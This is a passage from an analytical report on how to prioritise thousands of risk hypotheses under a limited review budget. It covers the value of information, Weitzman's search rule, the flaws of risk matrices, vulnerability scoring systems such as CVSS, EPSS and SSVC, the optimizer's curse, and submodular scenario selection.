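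Suppose that each hour of delay in seeing a message loses the user 3 units of value, and that they will next check their messages in two hours. An immediate alert then saves 6 units. Interrupting loses 4 units if the user is writing and 1 if they are catching up on routine matters. If the system estimates a 70% chance that they are writing, the expected loss from interrupting is 3.1 units, so the alert is worthwhile. If the user would check in half an hour anyway, the alert saves only 1.5 units and the system should wait. Three such messages together would save 4.5 units, which could justify a single alert covering all of them. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding up values this way can overstate the benefit, because messages that arrive together may be about the same thing.

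One author scored the urgency of 200 emails by hand, and the system's estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with those scores. This is encouraging for the urgency estimates, but it covers three days of one person's mail and doesn't test whether the alerts helped anyone. Microsoft employees were widely testing a version that sorted mail by urgency, while the version that also considered how disruptive an interruption would be was still a testbed.

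The user would never have looked at a hypothesis in a discard pile, so the loss from delay is the whole loss from the threat. The loss may also build up unevenly. An unpatched flaw may do no damage for months and then a great deal in the hour after an attacker finds it.

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, have revived interest in this calculation because they have to decide when to ask the user a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents compare the expected benefit of a question with the effort of answering it. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules in four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, and needed no tuning. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget of user attention for each task and compares them when they use the same amount of attention, as well as when they ask the same number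 of questions. The distinction matters for reviewers too, since ten yes-or-no questions take much less attention than ten requests to read a contract.

### Which hypothesis to investigate next

Sometimes an investigator is looking for one good answer, and finding it makes the remaining checks unnecessary. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his version, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each of which contains an unknown reward and costs something to open. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but she keeps only one reward, a point *The Gittins Index* (2025) emphasises.

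Weitzman gives each box a reservation price *z*. It is the size of the guaranteed reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between stopping with that reward and paying to open the box as well. If *x* is the unknown reward and *k* the cost of opening the box, *z* is the number that satisfies:

*k* = average of max(*x* − *z*, 0)

Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price next. She should stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

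Weitzman's example is a company choosing which of two technologies that do the same job to develop first. Developing alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Developing omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The company should try omega first because it has the higher reservation price, even though alpha alone is worth more on average (62.5 against 28, ignoring the delays and interest in Weitzman's version). Alpha's reservation price is 70 because, if the company already had a saving of 70, alpha would have a 50% chance of adding 30, for an average gain equal to its cost of 15. Omega's is 140 because it would have a 20% chance of adding 100 to a saving of 140, for an average gain equal to its cost of 20.

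Starting with omega and developing alpha only if omega fails is worth 78 on average. Starting with alpha is worth 75, because omega is still worth trying whichever saving alpha delivers, so the company always pays for both. With delays and interest included, Weitzman finds that starting with omega is still better, at 56.3 versus 55.9. In this kind of search, a long shot can be worth trying early because success would save the cost of everything after it.

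Suppose a company investigating a data leak has several hypotheses about how the data is getting out. Finding the leak is worth the same wherever it is, so Weitzman's rule reduces to checking the hypothesis with the highest probability per hour of work first. A hypothesis that has a 20% chance of being right and takes two hours to check should come before one that has a 50% chance and takes ten. Checking them in that order takes 10 hours on average, compared with 11 in the reverse order.

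In most lists of risks, finding one dangerous flaw doesn't make the next one harmless. The rewards of checking therefore add up, and reviewers do better to compare the value of each check with the time it takes. Choosing the most valuable set of checks that fits into a fixed number of hours is a knapsack problem. Starting with the checks that have the highest value per hour usually comes close to the best answer if each check is short compared with the total time available.

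Weitzman's rule can also fail under a review budget when only the best reward counts. If the company has time to develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, although omega has the higher reservation price. Weitzman acknowledged this and doubted that the rule would generalise easily. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, examined the case where Pandora may take a box without looking inside, much as a decision-maker may buy a precaution without confirming the threat. This option can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best point to stop.

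### When nobody knows the probability

These calculations require a probability, but there may be no record from which to estimate one for an unprecedented risk. For example, nobody has data on how often a blockade of a particular strait halts chip production.

The usual reply is that a decision often requires much less than an exact probability. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 5, two experts who put the risk at 20% and 60% can agree to buy the precaution, because both figures are well above the 5% break-even point. If the experts instead agree only that the probability is between 1% and 20%, the value of a perfect check by Howard's formula is between 0.95 and 4.75. A perfect check that costs 0.5 is therefore worth making at any probability in that range.

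If the check costs 2, the range alone doesn't determine whether to make it, so the decision-maker needs a rule for choosing under that range. Someone who relies on a best guess of 2% would value the check at 1.9 and skip it. Without the check, someone who plans for the worst case in the range would buy a precaution costing 5 to avoid an expected loss of 20. A perfect check would cut the worst-case average cost to 1, so this person would value it at 4 and make it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) treats the value of information as specific to the decision rule used in such situations.

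Worst-case planning makes a check appear worthless when the threat's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Without a check, the decision-maker takes the precaution, which costs 5. With a check, the worst case is that the threat is real, so the decision-maker still pays 5. An organisation following this rule would pay for every precaution without ever checking whether it was needed, and it could not afford to do that for 10,000 hypotheses.

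The minimax regret rule avoids this. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice in hindsight, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Buying the precaution can bring a regret of at most 5, if the threat was never real, while doing nothing can bring a regret of 95. The rule therefore also favours the precaution, but a check still has some value because it could remove the possible regret of 5.

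Even when the probabilities are known, minimising the average loss may be the wrong goal. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, models a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 on average, with a precaution costing a tenth of the loss. The average total loss is lowest when the warning system raises false alarms on 8% of safe days, but a decision-maker who could not survive a very bad month should accept them on 23% to limit very large total losses. The gap grows as the hazard becomes rarer.

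Ranges and robust rules help least with the most extreme hypotheses. If a catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars and a precaution costs a million dollars, the break-even probability is one in a million. Experts cannot credibly say whether an unprecedented scenario is more or less likely than that. An honest range would include probabilities above and below one in a million, but a selector couldn't use it to rank such scenarios.

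### When nobody knows the response

The formula also needs a list of the decision-maker's options. In *Value of information four examples*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a graduate student in operations research points out that decision analysis usually assumes a complete model of the situation. The student suggests that in choosing a career, identifying the options is probably harder than picking one.

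The same may be true of a new kind of threat. If nobody knows how to prevent it, the formula gives a value of zero, since no answer would change what anyone does. But people may look for a response only after they hear about the threat. Suppose showing the unlikely threat to an engineer has a 10% chance of leading to a precaution that costs 5. Showing and checking it is then worth about 0.5 (10% of 4.75) instead of nothing. The 10% is a guess, but so is zero, and zero is a worse guess if the engineer is good. Analysts can also start from an existing plan and look for the conditions in which it would fail, as they do in scenario discovery, so that each hypothesis is relevant to a decision from the start.

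### When hypotheses affect one another

Two hypotheses together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. Suppose two threats to the same server each carry an expected loss of 4, and switching the server off prevents both but causes a loss of 5. A decision-maker who hears about only one threat leaves the server on, so either hypothesis alone is worth nothing. One who hears about both expects a loss of 8 and switches the server off, for a gain of 3. If each expected loss were 6, hearing about either threat would be enough to get the server switched off, and showing the other would add nothing.

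Hypotheses also affect one another's priority because they compete for the reviewer's time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied several AI agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a fact it needs and can either search old records for it or ask the person, who answers one question at a time. The paper proves that no method of scoring each question separately will always pick the right one to answer first.

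In their example, question A is urgent, but the agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Question B is less urgent, and the agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only questions, the person should answer A first. Adding question C, which is the least urgent but which only the person can answer, reverses the order of A and B even though neither has changed. The person should then answer B first while the agent searches for A's answer, because a successful search leaves the person free for C.

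The practical damage may be small if the selector takes some account of these links. Finding the best plan soon becomes impractical as tasks are added, so Wang and colleagues also tested a shortcut that considers how the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 0.07% higher than the best plan's and 18–31% lower than that of three standard rules. These cases had only three or four tasks, and the method was given all the relevant probabilities, so it is much less clear how well it would work with thousands of hypotheses and rough estimates.

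Weitzman's boxes also have partial answers. In *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) showed that reservation prices still give the best order for many kinds of searcher who learn about the boxes as they go. *Nested search* (2026) extends the approach to boxes that reveal their contents gradually and whose rewards are related through a tree structure. This could suit a search that moves from a broad hypothesis, such as a weakness in a login system, to specific flaws within it.

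### When the calculation costs too much

Estimating *p*, *L* and *c* also takes time. A person who spent five minutes on each of 10,000 hypotheses would need more than 800 hours, which may be far more than the review budget. An AI model can produce the estimates with little human time, though errors in them cause other problems.

Rough estimates are often enough. Horvitz and colleagues found that their system judged emails well using only two classes of urgency. A team can also make rough estimates for every hypothesis and refine only those near the cut-off, where a better estimate could change which hypotheses it reads.

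A team can rule out some checks without estimating any probabilities. If the decision-maker will respond sensibly with or without a check, the check can save at most the time or money the precaution would take. When a precaution takes ten minutes and confirming the threat takes an hour, the team should skip the check and either take the precaution or leave the threat alone.

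## Scoring and ranking thousands of hypotheses

A team that can't estimate the value of checking each hypothesis usually scores them all and checks the highest-scoring ones first. The simplest scores combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Even a perfect score of this kind would give a high rank to a likely and severe threat that everyone is already handling, which needs no review. Many common scores also fail to rank larger expected losses above smaller ones.

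### Probability-times-severity grids

A risk matrix is a grid with probability bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Experts place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or number sets the risk's priority. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army grid that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4. The number in each cell is 0.4 times the likelihood score plus 0.6 times the severity score. A catastrophe that will "almost never" happen gets 2.8, the same as a highly likely event with marginal effects. The catastrophe gets this score whether "almost never" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million, although the expected loss is 10,000 times greater in the first case.

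Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that such grids can rank risks wrongly even when experts put every risk in the correct cell. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out one of his examples. Frequency and severity each have two bands, low and high. A risk that is low on both counts as low, a risk that is high on both counts as high, and the rest are medium. More severe events are rarer, so that frequency = *z* − severity. If both scales run from 0 to 1, the bands divide at 0.5 and *z* is 0.75, three of the risks look like this:

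| | Frequency | Severity | Grid rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent nuisance | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Occasional moderate harm | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Rare disaster | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The risk rated low is more than twice as large as either of the others. On this line, every medium risk has a product below 0.125 and every low risk has one above it, so the grid wrongly ranks every medium risk above every low one, whereas a coin toss would order half of those pairs correctly. Vatanpour and colleagues expect severe events to be rarer in most places where people use these grids, because earlier safety work has made the worst events uncommon.

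Adding more rows and columns doesn't remove the problem, as Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because the higher the severity, the lower the probability must be. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve. Any two cells that share an edge therefore contain some pairs of risks in the wrong order. A logarithmic scale turns the curves into straight lines, but the lines are diagonal, so the edges still can't follow them.

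Cox then set three conditions for a grid to get at least the extremes right. He required that every red risk be larger than every green one, that a small change could not turn a green risk straight to red, and that equal risks not be split between red and green. Only one three-colour pattern for a 3×3 grid meets these conditions. The top right cell is red, the whole left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow. Every risk in the lowest probability band is then green, however severe it is, so a list of unlikely catastrophes would be entirely green. If the bands are equal thirds, a risk with probability 0.3 and the maximum severity of 1 is green, while one with 0.35 for both is yellow despite being less than half as large.

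Grids also produce too many ties for long lists. Cox found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If experts spread 10,000 hypotheses evenly over a 5×5 grid, each cell would hold 400, and the grid would not help a team with time to read only 50 choose among the 400 in the top cell.

Ranking errors may be less common in practice than the theory suggests. Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data to place 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit on a grid. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, but the grid still ranked every medium risk above every low one. Errors appeared only after the researchers added four invented risks that fitted the same pattern. However, the grid did tie risks of very different sizes, since the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest.

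A team with usable estimates can plot them instead of sorting them into cells. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots 24 risks from AI by the severity and likelihood experts assigned to each. Plotting avoids errors caused by the cells but not errors in the estimates. Wall cites research showing that people treat probabilities below about 5% as zero, and many serious risk hypotheses fall in that range.

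### Four ways to rank software flaws

Software security has better evidence on scoring than most fields because researchers can compare old scores with later attacks. Four scoring methods are widely used in the field.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on features such as how an attacker would reach it and how much damage they could do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists flaws that attackers have already used. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a short series of questions, instead of a numerical score, to reach a recommended action.

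The consultant Heaton (2026), in *The patching rule that beats "just do the criticals"*, applied several cut-offs to 400,837 published flaws, of which 1,733 were in KEV:

| Rule | Flaws to patch | Share of all flaws | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or above | 198,716 | 50% | 89% | 0.8% |
| CVSS 9 or above | 54,012 | 13% | 36% | 1.2% |
| EPSS 10% or above | 17,217 | 4% | 74% | 7.4% |
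| EPSS 50% or above | 4,306 | 1% | 50% | 19.9% |

Patching only "critical" flaws, those with a CVSS score of 9 or above, takes three times as much work as the 10% EPSS rule and catches half as many of the exploited flaws. CVSS does badly here partly because it measures how much damage a flaw could do, and attackers may have no interest in even a devastating flaw.

However, the comparison may overstate EPSS's performance. EPSS scores change daily, and one flaw's score rose from 3.5% to 64% in the weeks before it entered KEV. A fair test has to use scores from before anyone knew the outcome. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after the flaw's publication. They gave each method a review budget of 5% of the flaws and counted how many of the flaws it selected entered KEV over the next 180 days.

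| | March–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Review budget | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Found by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Found by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

EPSS therefore found 40% of the later entries in 2025 and 27% in early 2026, compared with 74% in Heaton's count for a similar share of flaws. Hindsight may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws that reached KEV within the first 30 days, some of which may have been easier to spot. Random picks would have found about two of the 40, so both methods helped in 2025, but a team using either list would have missed most of the flaws later added to KEV.

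Tie-breaking decided most of the CVSS list. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, but the list had room for only 1,678 of them among its 1,919 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places in order of publication. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS total from five to nine, still well below EPSS. In early 2026, different choices could have given CVSS a total anywhere from one to five, so the result for that quarter doesn't show which method is better. A team that sorts by CVSS and stops when its time runs out is mostly relying on how its software orders tied flaws.

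The two lists had little in common, but the numbers are too small to show whether combining them is worthwhile. In 2025 the combined lists would have contained 3,570 flaws, including 19 of the 40, while an EPSS list extended to 3,837 flaws would have included 20. In early 2026 the combined lists would have included five of 11, compared with three for an EPSS list of similar length.

KEV is also an incomplete record of attacks. It had 1,812 entries by December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *Vulnerability Guides*, whereas Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* describes evidence that about 12,000 flaws are exploited every month. Some of the flaws that EPSS picked but KEV never listed were probably under attack, so these tests may understate EPSS's precision.

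The choice of outcome can greatly change the results. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, used vendors' reports of exploitation instead and measured a precision of 4.9% for EPSS, compared with 45.5% in earlier research by EPSS's developers. In the same test, KEV had a much higher precision, 74%, and a recall of 87%. However, KEV lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it, so a company can use it to decide what to patch now but not to predict which flaws will be exploited for the first time.

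EPSS scores can also come too late. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploit testing, cites research showing that they are often low or missing when serious flaws enter KEV. A new version of EPSS came out in June 2026, after the period that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied. Its makers report in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that its score for ranking exploited flaws above others rose from 0.514 to 0.633 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. If independent tests confirm this improvement, the new version should find more exploited flaws than the figures above suggest.

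### From a score to a deadline

SSVC began in 2019 as an attempt to improve on CVSS. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to set patching deadlines by four criteria, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* turns into two-way questions. The answers have 16 possible combinations, including these:

| In KEV | Exposed to the public internet | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline |
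|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Three of the questions are about the flaw, but the one about exposure depends on the agency's own systems. An agency can therefore have to patch the same flaw within three days on a public web server but within 60 days on an internal machine. A single published score can't reflect that difference. The tree's result is also an action, so the agency doesn't have to work out how to respond to a score such as 7.3.

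However, a decision tree doesn't limit how many flaws end up in its most urgent class. If 500 flaws have a three-day deadline and the team can patch only 50, the team still needs a way to rank them. Small errors also matter more than they would in a score, because one wrong answer can move a deadline from 60 days to three.

The security vendor Tenable challenges the question about automation because it found that attackers cannot automate the use of 61% of the flaws they are actively exploiting. This objection is weaker because CISA's table gives any flaw in KEV a deadline of 14 days or less, whether or not attackers can automate its use. The table is weak on flaws that skilled attackers use by hand before anyone has added them to KEV. Such a flaw on an internal machine can wait until the next major upgrade, even if it gives attackers total control.

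### The National Vulnerability Database stops analysing everything

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which for years aimed to analyse every published flaw. Its analysts add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products, which other organisations use to set priorities. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind.

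On 15 April 2026 NIST began giving priority to three classes of software flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists these as flaws in KEV, in software that the federal government uses, and in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. The database still lists all other flaws, but marks them and the old backlog as not scheduled for analysis. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitting organisation had already provided one.

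The change came just in time for a surge in new flaws. A February forecast put the 2026 total at about 50,000, and a later one put it at about 70,000. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the actual total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. At its 2025 pace, NIST would have analysed fewer than half of them.

NIST acknowledges that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE", a CVE being an entry in the public catalogue of flaws. Users can email NIST to request analysis of a CVE it has skipped. But they have to suspect that the flaw matters before they ask, and the missing analysis would help them see that. For example, a flaw in a program used mainly by hospitals abroad might get NIST's attention only after attackers had used it and CISA had added it to KEV.

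Trying to analyse everything had not produced good priorities either. In the 2025 group that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied, NIST had scored 15% of the flaws that later entered KEV, and 20% of the rest, within 30 days of publication. Only 40 of the flaws later entered KEV, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the analysts were reaching the dangerous flaws sooner. Even then, other organisations supplied most of the severity scores. When Martinuz and Ceravolo removed those scores, the number of later KEV entries found using CVSS fell from five to one. CVSS rankings therefore depend heavily on outside scores, and NIST's new policy is likely to increase that dependence.

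### Why the top of a long list is overrated

Even if a selector's scores are right on average, the top-ranked hypothesis will usually be less serious than its score suggests, because an upward error helps a hypothesis reach the top. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and analysed it for business decisions, where the project with the best forecast tends to disappoint.

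The effect grows with the length of the list. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, quotes an example in which every option has a true value of 0 and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of three options is overrated by about 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of 30 by about 2.

Real hypotheses do differ in seriousness. Suppose that their true values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors in their scores do too. The averages for the top hypothesis are then:

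| Hypotheses in the list | Top score | True value | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The errors vary as much as the true values, so on average half of the top score is error. The longer list still has a more serious hypothesis at the top. Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse makes the highest estimate too optimistic but doesn't make picking it a bad decision. A team that only reads from the top of this list loses nothing, but one that evacuates a building whenever a score passes 5 will do so too often.

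### Shrinking unreliable scores

The order of the list does suffer when some scores are less reliable than others, as they usually are. A generator may have tested one hypothesis thoroughly and guessed at another. The remedy that Smith and Winkler recommend is to combine each score with what was known about such hypotheses beforehand, which pulls the score towards the average. If true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (the variance is the square of the standard deviation), the best estimate is:

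estimate = score / (1 + error variance)

A speculative hypothesis with a score of 5 and an error variance of 4 shrinks to 5/5 = 1. A well-tested one with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 2/1.25 = 1.6, so it now ranks above the first.

Shrinkage can change an entire shortlist. Suppose that half of 10,000 hypotheses are speculative and half are well tested, with the same error variances as above. If they are ranked by raw score, the top 50 will almost certainly all be speculative, with an average true value of about 1.2. If they are ranked after shrinkage, the top 50 will almost certainly all be well tested, with an average true value of about 2.4, so reviewers would read hypotheses twice as serious without anyone gathering new information.

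However, the team has to know the variance of the true values. The two hypotheses swap ranks only if it is below 2.25. If it is 16, the speculative hypothesis's score shrinks only to 4, so it still ranks higher. A team can estimate this variance from hypotheses that reviewers have already checked, but there is no such record for unprecedented scenarios. Commenters on the forum post raise the same worry, and one suggests that a poor starting assumption could hide old mistakes instead of correcting them. Mild errors in the assumptions may not matter much, though. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a form of shrinkage reduced bias better than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

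Shrunken estimates suit decisions to act without further checks. When choosing what to check, the selector should keep the uncertainty next to the estimate instead of using it only to lower a hypothesis's rank. After shrinkage, the speculative hypothesis has an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.9, while the well-tested one has an estimate of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.45. If the organisation would act only on a true value above 2.5, the speculative hypothesis has about a 5% chance of qualifying and the well-tested one about 2%. A check on the speculative hypothesis is therefore more likely to change what the organisation does.

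### AI models as scorers

Only an automated scorer can read thousands of hypotheses, and AI models increasingly do this work. A scorer is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely turn out to be true. Models can be poorly calibrated on risk. *FORGE* cites a study in which language models answering SSVC's questions about software flaws consistently overestimated risk and agreed poorly with experts. Under CISA's table, if a model wrongly rates an exposed flaw that is not in KEV as one that lets attackers automate an attack and gain total control, the deadline for that flaw falls from 60 days to three.

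The Project Glasswing figures suggest the same, since both the outside firms and the maintainers rated flaws high or critical much less often than Claude did. But the optimizer's curse could explain part of this gap. People reviewed findings that Claude had rated highly, and some of those would have been overrated even if Claude's errors had been equally common in both directions. To measure a general tendency to exaggerate, people would also have to rate a random sample of the findings that Claude rated low.

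If a model exaggerates every score by two points, the ranking stays the same, and a team can correct the scores by comparing them with reviewers' verdicts. Exaggeration that pushes nearly everything into the top categories is worse, because it creates ties like those at 9.8 in CVSS. If a model gives 10,000 hypotheses whole-number scores from 1 to 10, an average of 1,000 will share each score.

Asking the model which of two hypotheses is more serious avoids these ties and doesn't require it to use a scale consistently. The difficulty is the number of comparisons, since 10,000 hypotheses form about 50 million pairs. An efficient sorting method needs about 120,000 comparisons, but a single wrong answer can then put a hypothesis far from its proper place. Filtering first reduces the number of comparisons. Sorting the 518 hypotheses that passed the filter in the earlier example would take only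 about 4,000.

The order in which a model reads two hypotheses may also affect its choice. A team can test for this by asking again with the order reversed and treating the pair as tied if the answer changes, which doubles the number of queries. Reversing the order wouldn't reveal a model's preference for claims written by models similar to itself, because that preference would be the same both times. Comparisons also only rank hypotheses relative to each other. One of the 518 hypotheses will come first even if all of them are trivial, so the team needs a separate estimate of whether the top hypothesis is worth a person's time.

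## Choosing a varied set of scenarios

Even if every hypothesis has an accurate score, the ten with the highest scores can be a poor set to read. Suppose a generator produces ten versions of a story in which a blockade cuts off a company's chip supply. If the story deserves a high score, all ten may rank near the top, and a reviewer will learn little from reading more than the first. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in choosing documents to train an AI model. Many high-scoring documents would change the model in nearly the same way, so picking them all wastes the budget.

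### Diminishing returns and the greedy method

A selector can avoid this by estimating the value of a whole set of hypotheses instead of adding up separate scores. Write *f*(*S*) for the value of reading the set *S*. The function *f* is submodular if a hypothesis never contributes more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. In symbols, if *T* contains everything in *S*, and *x* is a hypothesis outside *T*:

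*f*(*S* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*T*)

Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, illustrate this with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. A new sensor adds less coverage if other sensors already cover part of its disc.

A hospital might similarly value emergency scenarios by the weak points they expose. In this example, the hospital fixes a weak point as soon as one scenario exposes it, so exposing it again is worth nothing. The numbers in brackets are the expected losses each repair would prevent.

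| Scenario | Weak points exposed | Value alone | Extra value after the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Backup power (6), staffing (5), helipad (1) | 12 | – |
| Flood | Backup power (6), staffing (5) | 11 | 0 |
| Cyberattack | Backup power (6), patient records (4) | 10 | 4 |
| Pandemic | Staffing (5), drug supplies (3) | 8 | 3 |
| Pharmacy fire | Drug supplies (3) | 3 | 3 |

If the hospital has time for two scenarios and takes the top two, it gets the storm and the flood. Together they are worth only 12, because the flood exposes nothing new. The greedy method also starts with the storm, but then adds the scenario with the largest extra value, the cyberattack, which brings the total to 16.

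The cyberattack and the pandemic are worth 18 together, more than the greedy pair, because they expose the two main weak points that the storm exposes and two others. Comparing every pair is easy with five scenarios. But there are about 3.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten of the 518 hypotheses that passed the filter in the earlier example, while the greedy method needs only about 5,000 calculations.

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that the greedy method selects a set worth at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best set of the same size (*Coresets Before Score Sets*, 2026). This holds if *f* is submodular, the empty set has a value of zero, adding a hypothesis never lowers the set's value, and the budget is a fixed number of hypotheses.

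The guarantee is better for small sets. *Approximate Submodularity and Its Implications in Discrete Optimization* (2019) gives it as 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*K* for *K* picks, which is 75% for two and 65% for ten. The hospital's greedy pair reaches 89% of the best value, while the two hypotheses that score highest separately reach 67%. According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. When hypotheses don't overlap at all, the best set is the top of the ranking, and the greedy method finds it.

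Risks can violate the submodularity condition. In the earlier example of two threats to one server, hearing about either threat alone was worth nothing, but hearing about both was worth 3. The greedy method gives each threat an extra value of zero, so it may never pick either. The guarantee also applies only to *f* as the selector calculates it, so the greedy method can choose a bad set if the scores are wrong.

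The hospital example also assumes that one scenario is always enough to get a weak point fixed. *Anchored Scenario Coverage for Failure-Aware First-Hit Batch Inverse Design* (2026), which is about choosing designs to test, uses a submodular measure that allows for partial coverage. Suppose each scenario has an independent 50% chance of prompting the hospital to fix each weak point it exposes. After the storm, the flood would then add 2.75 instead of nothing, but the cyberattack would still add more (3.5). Near-duplicates therefore have some value if readers may miss the point the first time.

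### Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

The hospital knew which weak points each scenario would expose. For a more complicated plan, analysts may have to find them by simulation. One method is scenario discovery, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 2000s. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, defines a scenario as a set of conditions in which a policy performs poorly. Analysts simulate the policy many times under different assumptions, mark the runs in which it fails, and use an algorithm to find a few conditions that those runs share.

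Bryant and Robert Lempert demonstrated the method in 2010 on a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. The simulation varied nine uncertain factors over 882 runs, and a run counted as a failure if the policy's economic cost was unacceptably high (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016, *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*). Of these runs, 89 failed, according to the EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, which uses the same data.

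The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box containing every run. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. In the tutorial, it ends with a box in which every run is a failure, but the box takes six conditions to describe and contains only 51% of the failures.

The analyst can go back to an earlier, larger box. The tutorial does this and drops a condition that could be due to chance, which leaves three: biomass is scarce, its backstop price is high, and demand for transport barely responds to price. These conditions hold in 76% of the failures. Of the runs that meet them, 72% are failures, compared with 10% of all runs. Researchers in this field call the 76% figure coverage and the 72% figure density, which are the same as recall and precision.

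Decision-makers can then discuss one scenario instead of 89 failed runs. However, the other 21 failures don't fit the description, and the algorithm found no second box that met the tutorial's threshold. The percentages also don't measure how likely failure is, because the runs cover each factor's range without regard to which values are most likely. Changing the algorithm may not help much. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) tested one that can make slanted cuts, and it did no better than the established methods.

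Scenario discovery could also summarise the stories from an AI simulation platform like the one Forethought proposes. Because it starts from the failures, it wouldn't rank a disaster last just because it was rare. But two disasters in 300 runs are too few to reveal a pattern, so the platform would need many more runs. Lempert (2016) describes a water-management project that tested strategies on 24,000 possible futures.

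### Choosing scenarios that are both dangerous and different

A set made up only of a plan's worst failures can lack variety. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) therefore selects for both vulnerability and diversity, and applies the method to climate-resilient infrastructure in Africa's Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins. Scenarios chosen to test one plan may also be a poor guide to the others, because different plans fail under different conditions (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018, *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*).

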